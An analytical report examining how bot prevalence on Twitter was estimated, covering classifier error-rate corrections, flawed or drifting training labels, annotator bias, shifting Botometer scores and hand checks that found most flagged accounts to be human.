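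Varol and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 0.15 and a false negative rate of 0.11, so it is tempting to correct their count of 9 to 15% with these figures. The sensitivity is then 0.89 and the specificity 0.85, which gives:

- for the estimate of 15%, (0.15 − 0.15) / 0.74 = 0%
- for the estimate of 9%, (0.09 − 0.15) / 0.74 = −8%

Taken literally, this would mean that the higher estimate consisted entirely of false positives and that the lower one was impossible. Even on a Twitter without bots, a tool that wrongly flagged 15% of humans would flag 15% of accounts, not 9%. Chance can't explain an estimate of −8% from 14 million accounts, so the error rates must be wrong for this population.

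The hand-labeled sample of Varol and colleagues covered the score range evenly, although far more accounts had low scores than high ones. The sample therefore overrepresented high-scoring humans, which inflated the false positive rate, and high-scoring bots, which inflated the sensitivity.

An invented population of 1,100 accounts shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that an evaluator labels one in five accounts above the threshold but only one in 20 below it:

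| Group | Accounts | Labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Humans above the threshold | 40 | 8 |
| Humans below the threshold | 960 | 48 |
| Bots above the threshold | 60 | 12 |
| Bots below the threshold | 40 | 2 |

In the population, the classifier flags 4% of humans and 60% of bots. In the labeled sample, it flags 8 of 56 humans (14%) and 12 of 14 bots (86%), close to the rates Varol and colleagues reported. The classifier flags 100 of the 1,100 accounts in the population, or 9.1%, which happens to be the true share of bots. Correcting this share with the population's error rates gives 9.1% again, but correcting it with the sample's error rates gives −7%.

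This sampling is a valid and efficient way to get labels for the difficult cases, as long as the evaluator then weights each labeled account by the number of accounts it stands for. In the invented example, counting each labeled account above the threshold as five and each one below it as 20 would recover the correct rates. Varol and colleagues reported a weighted figure only for overall accuracy, the 86% mentioned earlier, not for the two error rates.

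The accuracy alone still limits what the true share of bots could be. If the 86% accuracy and the 9% estimate refer to the same threshold, and the labels are right, the tool misclassified 14% of accounts. If all of these were missed bots, the true share was 9 + 14 = 23%. If instead all the flagged accounts were human, they make up 9 of the 14 points of error, and the other 5 must be missed bots, so the true share was 5%. The published data for this model are therefore compatible with anything from 5 to 23%, a much wider range than 9 to 15%.

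### Is counting flagged accounts circular?

Gallwitz and Kreil's charge of circularity is a more basic objection, and they derive it from the way an ideal classifier works. Such a classifier, meaning one that makes as few errors as possible, flags an account only if

π × P(x | bot) > (1 − π) × P(x | human)

where x is everything the classifier knows about the account and π is the share of accounts that are bots. If half of all accounts are bots, the classifier should flag any account whose features are more common among bots than among humans. If 15% are bots, the features should be at least 5.7 times as common among bots, and if 5% are, at least 19 times. Choosing a threshold is therefore equivalent to assuming a value for π. Researchers who expect few bots will choose a high threshold and find few, and Gallwitz and Kreil call this "a textbook example of circular reasoning".

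One way to test the objection is to apply several thresholds to the same invented population, in which 10% of accounts are bots:

| Threshold | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Flagged share | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Medium | 50% | 2% | 6.8% | 10% |
| High | 20% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |

The flagged share varies by a factor of eight across thresholds, so Gallwitz and Kreil are right about uncorrected counts, which include all the Botometer figures in the table at the start of this report. But the corrected estimate is 10% at every threshold. Sensitivity describes only bots and specificity describes only humans, so neither depends on how many of each there are, and researchers can measure both using labels that don't come from the classifier. The assumption behind the threshold then affects the estimate's precision but not the value it converges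 to.

A researcher could try to correct the count by repeating it, guessing the share of bots, setting the threshold accordingly, using the flagged share as the new guess, and continuing until the number stops changing. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, shows that one such method, CDE-Iterate, can settle on a wrong answer even with unlimited data. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which he calls "Adjusted Classify & Count", gives the right answer with unlimited data if the features of bots and of humans are each distributed the same way in the labeled data as in the population of interest.

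Gallwitz and Kreil limit their argument to "unvalidated classification results", but then conclude that there is little hope that tools like Botometer have any value for estimating prevalence. The circularity argument doesn't support such a broad conclusion, though in some cases the tool's error rates do. Even if all 516 German politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data serve as known humans, the false positive rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, which gives the corrected prevalence estimate a standard error of about 20 points. With all 4,134 accounts, the corrected estimate's standard error is only about 2 points. That estimate would be useful if those accounts were a fair sample of Twitter's bots and humans.

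The safest way to get a classifier's error rates is to label a random sample of the accounts being studied. Counting the bots in that sample already gives an estimate of prevalence, and scoring the remaining accounts makes it somewhat more precise. With the low threshold in the table, 1,000 random labels combined with a million scores are about as informative as 1,450 random labels alone. This helps when each label takes a lot of work, but it is a much smaller role than classifiers have played in most bot studies.

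### Using old error rates on new accounts

The saving is larger if researchers can reuse the same labels, for example to track the monthly share of bots. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain that reusing labels requires an assumption about what has stayed the same, and that different assumptions lead to different estimates.

One possibility is that bots and humans each get the same scores as before, and only their proportions have changed. The Rogan-Gladen correction relies on this. Another is that an account with a given score is as likely to be a bot as before. Suppose that a researcher labeled accounts in a month when the low threshold flagged 17% of them and 10% were bots. In that month 47% of the flagged accounts were bots, as were 2.4% of the others. The two assumptions then give these estimates for a later month:

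| Flagged share in the later month | Estimate if bots and humans score as before | Estimate if each score means the same as before |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 20% | 13% |
| 17% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 0% | 7% |
| 8% | Below 0% | 6% |

The first assumption magnifies any change in the flagged share, and the second shrinks it. Under the second, the estimate always falls between 2.4% and 47%, whatever the true share of bots is. This brings back a weaker form of the circularity, because the estimate is pulled toward the share of bots in the month when the researcher labeled the accounts. Adding up Botometer's calibrated scores as if they were probabilities has the same problem, because those scores reflect the share of bots in the training data.

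Wu and Resnick find that the choice matters less when the classifier is more accurate. They also suggest that it is more reasonable to assume each class scores as before when belonging to a class causes the features the classifier measures. This fits bots fairly well, since software determines when and what a bot account posts. But the assumption fails if the people who run the bots change the software.

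## Where did the labels come from, and why did they stop fitting?

To correct a count for a classifier's errors, researchers need some accounts known to be bots and others known to be people. On Twitter they rarely had either, so they relied on indirect evidence. They labeled an account a bot because it had contacted a decoy, because they had bought it from a seller of fake followers, or because a volunteer had looked at its profile and judged it to be one.

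### What the labels record

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined 28 such collections and found 58 papers that used at least one of them. These are the main ways in which accounts got their labels:

| How researchers chose the accounts | Label | What they knew about each account |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys ("honeypots") logged whoever contacted them | Bot | It approached a decoy |
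| They bought followers from online sellers | Bot | A seller controlled what it followed |
| They took accounts from Botwiki, a list of creative bots | Bot | It is openly a bot |
| They looked for links to blacklisted sites | Bot | It had posted a malicious link |
| They took accounts without such links from the same search | Human | It had not posted a malicious link |
| They listed verified celebrities | Human | A real person has that name |
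| They asked a question or set a CAPTCHA (a "prove you're not a robot" test) | Human | Somebody responded once |
| They paid crowdworkers to judge profiles | Either | Enough workers agreed |

None of these methods produces a representative sample of bots or people. The bots on Botwiki don't pretend to be human, so they may behave quite differently from bots that pose as voters. When Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botwiki's bots through Botometer in May 2019, it classified 60.7% of them as human. The human accounts are unusual too, since most Twitter users are not celebrities and many would not answer a stranger's question.

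### Thirty-five seconds an account

Hand labeling avoids some of these problems because researchers can apply it to any account. Varol and colleagues hand-labeled the 3,000 accounts they used to update Botometer, and they describe the process in unusual detail.

Four volunteers helped with the labeling. The team showed the annotators examples of bot and human accounts but gave them no precise instructions, on the grounds that no simple set of rules can settle whether an account is a bot. The annotators looked at each account's profile, its tweets and retweets, and its exchanges with other users, then labeled it "human", "bot" or "undecided". Some accounts were clearly bots, for instance because they retweeted every message of another account within seconds. On average, the annotators spent 33 seconds on an account they labeled human and 37 seconds on one they labeled a bot.

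The team dropped the undecided accounts. The published data contain 1,747 humans and 826 bots, and the other 427 of the original 3,000 accounts are presumably the undecided ones. Bots make up 32% of the published accounts. They would make up 28% of the full sample if all 427 missing accounts were human, and 42% if all were bots. Dropping the undecided accounts also makes any classifier look better, because people found them the hardest to classify.

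To see how reliable the labels were, the team gave at least 10% of the accounts to more than one annotator. Pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of these. That sounds fairly good, but two people who labeled accounts at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each label 30% of accounts as bots at random. They would both say "bot" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the accounts and both say "human" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree on 58%. The observed 75% is 17 points higher, and perfect agreement would be 42 points higher, so kappa is 17/42, or about 0.40. Varol and colleagues report 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

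The correction for chance matters more when the target is rarer. If two annotators each label a random 5% of accounts as bots, they will agree on 90.5% of all accounts.

Varol and colleagues call their kappa "moderate" but conclude that the results suggest high confidence in the labels, which seems too generous. If two annotators are equally accurate and err independently, 75% agreement means that each is right about 85% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75). The implied error rate of about 15% is as large as the team's highest estimate of the share of bots. The annotators could have been even less accurate if they shared a mistaken idea of what a bot looks like and so agreed on the wrong answer.

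With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier agreed with the annotators on 79% of accounts, which is more often than the annotators agreed with each other. With labels this noisy, it is hard to tell whether a disagreement is the classifier's mistake or the annotator's. Annotators agreed with each other less on accounts with scores above 0.8 than on those below 0.4, so they had more trouble recognizing bots than recognizing humans.

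Hays and colleagues point out that hand-labeled datasets depend on the assumption that people are very good at telling bots from humans, and they found no robust evidence for that assumption. They still use the labels as ground truth because nothing better is available.

### How "content polluters" became bots

The honeypot accounts in Botometer's training data were originally labeled "candidate content polluters" rather than bots. In *Seven Months with the Devils*, Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011) ran 60 honeypots on Twitter for seven months and caught 36,000 of these accounts. They used the term for spammers, accounts that spread malware, and other disruptive users. A related paper, Lee, Caverlee and Webb's *The Social Honeypot Project*, also describes the honeypots as a way to uncover spammers.

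Six years later, Varol and colleagues described 15,000 accounts from this collection as "manually verified Twitter bots". Botometer version 4 drew its class of "simple bots" from the same collection. Gallwitz and Kreil note that these accounts were the largest group of bots in Botometer's 2019 training data, although the original study never claimed that they were automated.

Many of the spammers probably used software, so the new label may fit most of them. But the honeypots caught accounts for behaving like spammers, which a person can do by hand. A classifier trained on these accounts learns to recognize the spammers of 2009 and 2010, whether or not they were automated. Gallwitz and Kreil also found accounts of human political activists that somebody had labeled as bots for taking part in "follow trains", in which activists follow each other to gain followers quickly.

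### Do people see their opponents as bots?

Annotators who get no rules rely on their own idea of a bot, which their politics may influence. In *Disagree?*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) asked 151 participants whether each of 24 Twitter accounts was a human or a social bot. The researchers expected participants to judge accounts with opposing views to be bots, especially when it was unclear whether the account was a human or a bot.

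The study's main result was negative, although it is often cited as evidence that people do this. Wischnewski (2022), whose doctoral thesis *Misinformation on social media* includes the experiment, explains that the researchers invented the profiles so that they could vary each one's politics and how automated it looked. Participants could generally tell the human-like profiles from the bot-like ones. Sharing a profile's politics made no significant difference overall, but it did among participants who were younger, had come across social bots before or spent more time on social media.

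Other studies found the effect more broadly. Wischnewski reports that in a follow-up with 223 American Twitter users, participants were more likely to see a profile as human if it shared their politics. *Not our kind of crowd!*, which includes a survey of 452 Twitter users, also concludes that partisanship distorts how people perceive bots and their ability to identify them. *Don't Agree?* (Vierjahn, 2021), a university summary of three of the experiments, adds that participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm an opinion they had already formed.

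The bias is probably real, though the evidence comes mainly from Americans judging openly partisan accounts. The 2021 experiment doesn't fully support Hays and colleagues' claim that annotators are "systematically biased" in this way. Still, the participants who showed the bias were those most familiar with social media and bots, and people who volunteer to label bots are likely to be familiar with both.

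Wischnewski suggests that some of these participants may have used "bot" as an insult, without believing that software ran the account. *You are a Bot!* supports this with data from Twitter. It collected 22 million English replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot" and used a language model to pick out more than 9 million accusations. Accusations rose steeply around 2017, and users mostly made them to deny that the other person was human. If the everyday meaning of the word has changed that much, annotators asked the same question in 2010 and 2020 may have answered it differently.

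### A dataset that one question could solve

Disputed labels would matter less if the datasets still captured some general difference between bots and people. Hays and colleagues tested whether they do, reasoning that if a few yes-or-no questions could separate the bots from the humans in a dataset, either bots were easy to detect or the dataset was too simple.

Researchers trained decision trees that used at most four questions about each account. On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets, a single question was enough for 98% accuracy, compared with 76% from calling every account a bot. The best published model, a deep neural network, was only about two percentage points more accurate than the single question.

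One question that worked was whether the account had used the word "earthquake". Hays and colleagues looked up some of the accounts labeled human and found that they had tweeted the word and that an automated account had then replied to ask about their situation. The humans came from an earlier project that used Twitter to gather information about natural disasters. They were in the dataset because they had tweeted about an earthquake, and they were confirmed as human when they answered the automated account.

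Other datasets had similar shortcuts. In twibot-2020, which crowdworkers had labeled, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy. The researchers who built it had started their search from well-known verified users and automatically labeled every verified account as human. In the honeypot data, two questions gave 91% accuracy, and an important one was when the account was created. Spam accounts don't last long, so few of those the honeypots caught were more than a month old when collection began.

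Researchers can't see a shortcut like this by looking at a neural network, and cross-validation within one dataset doesn't detect it either. Hays and colleagues therefore trained random forests on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which random guessing scores 0.5 whatever the share of bots.

| Dataset | Questions per account (at most) | Decision tree, tested on the same dataset | Random forest, trained on the other datasets |
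|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| caverlee-2011 (honeypots) | 2 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The forests scored between 0.71 and 0.83 on the datasets they had trained on, but did little better than guessing on most of the others. The clearest exceptions are the two Cresci datasets and midterm-2018. Hays and colleagues attribute these exceptions to datasets that share accounts or that the same research group collected in similar ways.

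Scores this low cannot support a reliable count of bots. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. That divisor is 0.04 for gilani-2017, so the correction would multiply any error in the flagged share by 25. For twibot-2020, it would multiply the error by ten.

Botometer's developers hoped to handle the variety of bots by training a separate classifier for each type. But Hays and colleagues found that datasets of the same type also differed. A decision tree with at most four questions identified which of seven datasets a spam account came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.14 for guessing. One question separated the two sets of purchased followers almost perfectly. Human accounts from six datasets could also be partly sorted by dataset (0.43, compared with 0.17 for guessing). Hays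 and colleagues conclude that adding more datasets of this kind would not help much.

### Bots that the classifier had never seen

Five years earlier, *LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018) had run a similar test on a larger scale. The researchers gathered more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 families, including one whose accounts tweeted only quotations from *Star Wars* novels. They also gathered over a million accounts that they assumed to be ordinary users. About 700,000 of the bots came from DeBot, a service that looks for accounts whose tweets are suspiciously synchronized, so the "ground truth" labels for those accounts were another detector's output.

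Their best classifier was almost 98% accurate when trained on every family. They then left one family at a time out of the training data ("leave one botnet out") and measured how much of that family the classifier caught. With families of equal size, it caught 58% on average. The figure for individual families ranged from 98% to less than 1%, and was 2% for one group of accounts that spammed job offers.

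Echeverría and colleagues report a similar average, 55%. They tested only bots at this step, so the figure is a sensitivity. Flagging accounts by coin toss would catch half the bots but also flag half of all users, whereas the classifier trained on every family wrongly flagged only about 1% of users. Their description of the average as "almost as bad as random" is therefore too harsh.

The drop would still make an estimate of bot prevalence too low. Suppose that 10% of accounts are bots, all from new families, and that a researcher believes the classifier catches 94% of bots when it really catches 58%. Even with no false positives, the classifier would flag 5.8% of accounts, and the researcher's corrected estimate would be 5.8% / 0.94, or about 6%. If the bots were all job-offer spammers, the estimate would be close to zero.

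Some families of bots became easy to detect once the classifier was trained on a few examples. For one family of spambots, the share detected rose from under 1% to 72% with eight examples and to 95% with 32. For bots caught by honeypots, it rose only from 80% to 84%, even with 256 examples. Labeling a small batch of accounts from the population being studied can therefore help a great deal, but only if the batch includes some of the new bots and the labelers recognize them.

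### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci and colleagues object strongly to the paper by Hays and colleagues. They have a stake in the dispute because Cresci led the work on cresci-2015 and cresci-2017, and two of his co-authors helped build Botometer.

Cresci and colleagues consider it unfair to compare a simple rule fitted to one dataset with a detector meant for general use, particularly when the rule uses information that went into the labels, such as whether Twitter had verified the account. But Hays and colleagues use their rules to show what the datasets contain, and say they don't propose them as useful detectors. Cresci and colleagues accept that such rules can reveal biases.

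Cresci and colleagues also complain that Hays and colleagues present a weakness as new when the field had long acknowledged it. The LOBO test and the Botometer team's own tests on unfamiliar datasets support this complaint. Cresci and colleagues are also right that Hays and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on labeled accounts. Other methods look for groups of accounts that act in coordination, and the results don't show whether those methods would fail too.

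They also argue that biased datasets are unavoidable. One operator typically creates many bots for one purpose, so bots come in networks of similar accounts. Nobody can draw a random sample of these networks, because nobody knows how many there are and their operators are trying to hide them. On this view, the datasets' peculiarities come from the bots themselves rather than from careless collection.

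This may well be true of the bots, but it doesn't explain the earthquake shortcut, which was in the human accounts. Nobody was hiding those accounts, and the researchers could have collected them differently. And if no representative sample of bots is possible, the argument undermines prevalence estimates more than anything in the paper by Hays and colleagues does. A detector that finds one network can still be useful to someone who wants to remove that network. But to correct a count, a researcher needs to know what share of all bots the detector catches, including bots from networks nobody has discovered.

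### Label drift and population drift

Labels that fit when researchers made them can stop fitting in two ways. Label drift occurs when old labels stay in use after their meaning changes or after they stop being true of the accounts. Population drift occurs when the population of accounts changes, so error rates measured on the old accounts no longer apply.

Labels can drift even when the accounts in a dataset stay the same. The accounts labeled content polluters in 2011 had been relabeled as bots by 2017. The rule that a verified account must be human made sense in 2020, when twibot-2020 relied on it, but it became less reliable after Twitter let users pay for the blue check mark. A label can also become false for a single account. If a person sold their account to a spammer, every dataset that included it would still label it "human".

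The best evidence of population drift comes from Varol and colleagues, whose model scored newer bots much lower than the old honeypot bots. To separate population drift from label drift, a researcher could ask new annotators to label the old accounts from their old tweets. If the new labels differed from the original ones, the labels would have drifted. If they matched but the detector made more errors on recent accounts, the population would have drifted.

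Accounts also disappear. In spring 2019, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tried to score the 2,573 accounts that Varol and colleagues had labeled about three years before. They couldn't get a valid score for 412 of them (16%), mostly because the accounts had become private or no longer existed. Echeverría and colleagues found that Twitter had suspended all but one account in one family of spambots. The bots still available for testing are therefore disproportionately ones Twitter missed.

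Other accounts go quiet. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser examined 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly scored above 0.76, after the tool's developers suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. They found only one such account, which automatically reposted a politician's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others were largely inactive. People still ran them, but the classifier had little recent activity to use.

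### The same accounts, scored every day

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also measured how much scores vary over a short period. From 3 March to 2 June 2019 they scored their whole collection with version 3 of Botometer every night. This table shows how many accounts were above the German election study's threshold of 0.76 on at least one day and below it on at least one other:

| Group | Accounts | Crossed the threshold |
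|---|---|---|
| New bots (mostly from Botwiki) | 928 | 27.2% |
| German-language bots | 27 | 22.2% |
| Bots labeled by Varol and colleagues | 699 | 13.9% |
| German politicians | 516 | 7.4% |
| Humans labeled by Varol and colleagues | 1,462 | 3.1% |
| Members of the US Congress | 502 | 0.6% |

More than a quarter of the new bots would have counted as bots on some days and as humans on others. With a CAP threshold of 0.25, the figures rose to 37.5% of the new bots and 10.7% of the German politicians.

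Three months is too short for many of the labels to have gone out of date. The scores changed largely because Botometer scored accounts on their latest 200 tweets, which an active bot can replace within days. Accounts in the human groups crossed the 0.76 threshold less often, probably because most of their scores were far below it.

These changes affect the list of suspected bots more than the total. If as many accounts rise above the threshold as fall below it, the count stays the same while the accounts in it change. The changes therefore affect a study that compares what "bots" and "humans" say more than one that reports only a percentage. But Rauchfleisch and Kaiser are right that either kind of study would be hard to replicate from one day's scores.

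### The Congress reversal

Botometer's results changed most for accounts whose labels nobody disputes. In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil used it to score the members of the US Congress who were on Twitter. At the common threshold of 0.5, it classified 47% of them as bots. When they repeated the test in May 2019, it classified only 0.4% as bots, or about two people.

Gallwitz and Kreil suggest that the developers may have added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. Version 3, which recalibrated the scores, also came out between the two tests and could explain part of the change.

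But their results for other groups make a general improvement look unlikely. In May 2019 Botometer still misclassified 10.5% of NASA-related accounts, 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. If the tool had become better at recognizing professionals who tweet for work, these figures should have been low as well. The German politicians' scores were also much less stable than those of members of Congress, although language may explain that.

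This happened because the detector changed, not because of label drift or population drift. The members of Congress were still human, and they are unlikely to have changed their tweeting habits so completely in a year. If their accounts were in the detector's training data, they could no longer show how it classifies human accounts it was not trained on.

The choice of test accounts can determine the corrected estimate. Suppose Botometer flags 15% of some population and catches 80% of bots. The corrected share of bots is 18% using the false positive rate for Congress (0.4%), but 4% using the rate for Nobel laureates (12%). Neither group is much like the general public. Cresci and colleagues make this objection to Gallwitz and Kreil's tests on public figures, whose accounts are often run by social media teams, but it applies to the low false positive rate as much as to the high ones.

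### Accounts written by language models

All the datasets that Hays and colleagues tested date from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Twitter ended academic access to its data in April 2023, so researchers had only a few months after ChatGPT's release to collect newer accounts through that access. Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues write in *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) that some bots now use ChatGPT to produce human-like posts, and that the high price of Twitter's data has made bots harder to study.

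In the 2025 revision of their paper, Cresci and colleagues say that many new detectors still rely at least partly on obsolete training data. They also warn that the accounts in a dataset usually predate its publication by a few years. Some researchers now doubt that bot detection has a future, partly because of generative AI, and Cresci and colleagues describe the task as "nowhere near" solved.

The accuracy figures from the older datasets therefore don't measure how well current detectors recognize accounts whose posts are written by language models. A language model can vary its wording and answer other users sensibly, which should make features based on text less useful. Using one doesn't by itself change when an account posts or which accounts it promotes, so features based on timing and networks may remain more useful, at least until operators disguise those too.

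Human judges face the same difficulty, and the older results on them don't carry over either. The volunteers who labeled accounts for Varol and colleagues could look for stock photographs and instant retweets, and the 2021 experiment used invented profiles with visibly different levels of automation. Someone with 35 seconds to judge a fluent account that holds conversations would have far fewer clues.

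Two older tests for confirming that an account is human have also become unreliable. The people in cresci-2017 counted as genuine because they had answered a question in ordinary language, which a bot with a language model can now do. Other datasets relied on CAPTCHAs, and Giroux and colleagues mention the concern that AI can now pass these too. A researcher who used either test today could label the most capable bots as human, and a detector trained on those labels would learn to do the same.

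Giroux and colleagues propose that detectors should at least report the uncertainty of each classification. Their model distinguishes uncertainty due to noisy or overlapping data from uncertainty due to its own limits. An operator could then act on the cases with low uncertainty and gather more data on the rest. This would help with accounts that look strange or ambiguous. But the model could misclassify a bot that closely resembles the humans in its training data and still report low uncertainty.

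Researchers can be certain of their labels if they run the bots themselves. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite an earlier experiment in which Grimme and colleagues did this, and Botometer failed to reliably classify their automated and partly automated accounts. Repeating the experiment with bots that use language models would show whether a detector catches those bots, but not how closely they resemble other people's bots.

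## Why did different methods and hand checks disagree?

Few researchers had labels they could trust, so they usually checked a bot count by running a second detector on the same accounts or by reviewing some of the accounts by hand. Both kinds of check often disagreed with the original count, and hand checks also disagreed with each other.

### The same total from different accounts

Two detectors can flag similar shares of accounts without flagging the same accounts. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) used Botometer on accounts that had posted hashtags such as #IStandWithPutin, and classed 20% of them as bots. The researchers checked this with Bot Sentinel, which looks for "inappropriate" accounts, including trolls and coordinated accounts as well as bots. Bot Sentinel needs at least ten messages per account, so the comparison covered only 2,661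 accounts. Botometer flagged 25.3% of these and Bot Sentinel 26.5%. The researchers took the similar totals as a sign that Botometer had measured the share of bots accurately.

But the two tools gave the same answer for only 61.9% of the accounts. These three percentages are enough to work out the whole table:

| | Bot Sentinel flags | Bot Sentinel doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botometer flags | 183 | 490 | 673 |
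| Botometer doesn't flag | 523 | 1,465 | 1,988 |
| Total | 706 | 1,955 | 2,661 |

Two tools that flagged 673 and 706 accounts at random would agree on 61.6% of accounts, and both would flag about 179. The real tools agreed only slightly more often than that (kappa is about 0.01).

Bot Sentinel flagged 27% of the accounts that Botometer called bots and 26% of those that Botometer called human. The researchers attribute the disagreement to Bot Sentinel's broader target, but a tool with a broader target should have flagged most of Botometer's bots as well as many other accounts. It seems unlikely that both tools were picking out bots in this sample. Combining them wouldn't help much, because the estimated share of bots is 6.9% if both tools have to agree and 44.9% if one is enough.

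Cresci and colleagues acknowledge that different detectors often classify accounts inconsistently. In one study they cite, researchers applied Botometer, a software package called Tweetbotornot, and a rule for "heavy automation" to 122,884 accounts that had taken part in political debates in five Western democracies. All three methods found bots in every debate, but their results differed greatly. The researchers concluded that neither triangulation (using several methods at once) nor manual validation solves the basic problems.

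When two methods disagree, triangulation alone doesn't show which one is right. Even methods that agree may be making the same mistakes, for instance because they learned from the same datasets.

### Fifty tweets a day, or 165

The simplest detection methods count tweets. Howard and Kollanyi treated accounts that posted more than 50 tweets a day as bots. Thieltges, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter*, call this kind of limit arbitrary and try to calculate a better one. They collected about 900,000 tweets containing the word "Iran" over 24 hours during the protests at the end of 2017. A standard statistical rule for outliers gave a limit of 54 tweets a day, but to reduce errors they chose 165, which only the most active 5% of users exceeded.

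An account that tweets 100 times a day therefore counts as a bot under two of these rules and a human under the third. The calculated limits also depend on which accounts are in the sample. A limit set at the top 5% flags 5% of any population, even one with no bots, so it can't measure prevalence.

Thieltges and colleagues recognized this problem and labeled a tweet as a bot's only if it met at least two of four criteria. Three of these were a suspicious app, a nearly equal number of friends and followers, and text that duplicated another tweet without being a retweet. Requiring two criteria should reduce false alarms, but researchers still have to decide how many are enough.

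Very high tweet rates are good evidence of automation. One account in the Iran data averaged 1,082 tweets a day, or one every 80 seconds around the clock. But an entirely automated clock account that tweets once an hour posts only 24 times a day, so it stays under all three limits.

### Combining detectors

*BotPercent*, the method behind the estimates for Musk's polls, is a more serious attempt to combine several detectors. It trains three kinds of model on nine merged datasets with about 1.2 million users in total. The first kind uses profile features, as Botometer does. The second uses language models to process an account's description and its 20 latest tweets. The third analyzes the network of who follows whom.

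The method next calibrates each model by "temperature scaling". Classifiers are often overconfident, so it divides a model's raw output by a constant fitted on labeled accounts held out from training. For example, a raw output of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, and dividing it by 2 lowers the probability to 73%. The method then takes a weighted sum of the models' predictions, with weights also learned from held-out accounts, and counts an account as a bot if "bot" gets the higher total.

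The researchers tested the method on ten communities of 10,000 accounts, half of them bots, and then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Error in the estimated share of bots |
|---|---|
| Full method | +3.9% |
| Simple average instead of learned weights | +7.1% |
| Without the text models | +9.3% |
| Without the profile models | +15.2% |
| Without calibration | +23.8% |
| Without the network models | −33.8% |

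Combining models clearly helped here. Models that use different information make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out. Calibration helped by stopping overconfident models from dominating the sum. (For a single model it would have made no difference to the count, because dividing an output by a constant never moves it across the 50% line.)

However, even the full method classified only 73% of individual accounts correctly. The total was nearly right because the method mislabeled about as many humans as bots. If that accuracy refers to the balanced communities, as the reported scores suggest, the method wrongly flagged between a quarter and a third of humans. With the same error rates, it would report that 30 to 35% of accounts were bots in a community where only 10% were.

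The researchers do report accurate estimates for test communities with 10 to 90% bots, so the error rates must have been different there. But they drew all these communities from TwiBot-22, one of the method's nine training datasets, so the tests don't show how well it works on unfamiliar accounts. Some of the method's published estimates also fall below the tested range, including an average bot share of just under 7% in discussions of immigration and health care. At that level, even a small false positive rate could account for most of the estimate.

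Even perfect calibration wouldn't guarantee a correct count. Suppose 100 accounts each have a correctly estimated 30% probability of being a bot. About 30 are bots, but a method that counts only accounts above 50% will report none. Adding up the probabilities would fix this, but the procedure can't correct labels that were wrong in most of the datasets, because it uses those labels for training, calibration and weighting.

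### Looking at the flagged accounts

Gallwitz and Kreil directly inspected accounts that Botometer had flagged. They began by asking Tobias Keller, the first author of the German election study, for examples of the roughly 83,000 social bots it had reported. According to their opinion piece, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, Keller sent four hand-picked accounts. All four belonged to German businesses that had nothing to do with politics, and none appeared to be automated.

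Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated the study and got 51.8% bots instead of 9.9%. To see what the 270,572 flagged followers were, they sorted them by score and took every 2,500th, for a sample of 109. They examined the timing of each account's tweets, the apps it had used and its exchanges with other people.

Gallwitz and Kreil judged all 109 accounts to be false alarms. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and they found that any new account scored close to the maximum after its first tweet. One of these users had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Many other accounts had been inactive for months or years. Six had shared something from a game app, and another belonged to a local branch of the conservative party CDU, which often shared its Facebook and Instagram posts on Twitter.

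Inactive accounts couldn't cause the same problem in the vaccine study by Dunn and colleagues, because every account in it had recently tweeted a relevant keyword. Botometer had flagged 197,971 of those accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by user number and took every 1,500th, for a sample of 132. Eleven no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, they found that 116 were run by people and showed no sign of automation.

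At least 18 of these accounts belonged to people who used their real names and had academic or professional credentials, including a pediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. Others belonged to organizations such as the Canadian Academy of the History of Pharmacy. At least two accounts were in the study only because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog, and the appeal contained the word "vaccinations".

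The five automated accounts included a feed of Dutch research jobs and a bot that retweeted anything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy. None had tried to spread criticism of vaccines. If the sample is representative, about 190,000 of the accounts that Dunn and colleagues counted as bots were human.

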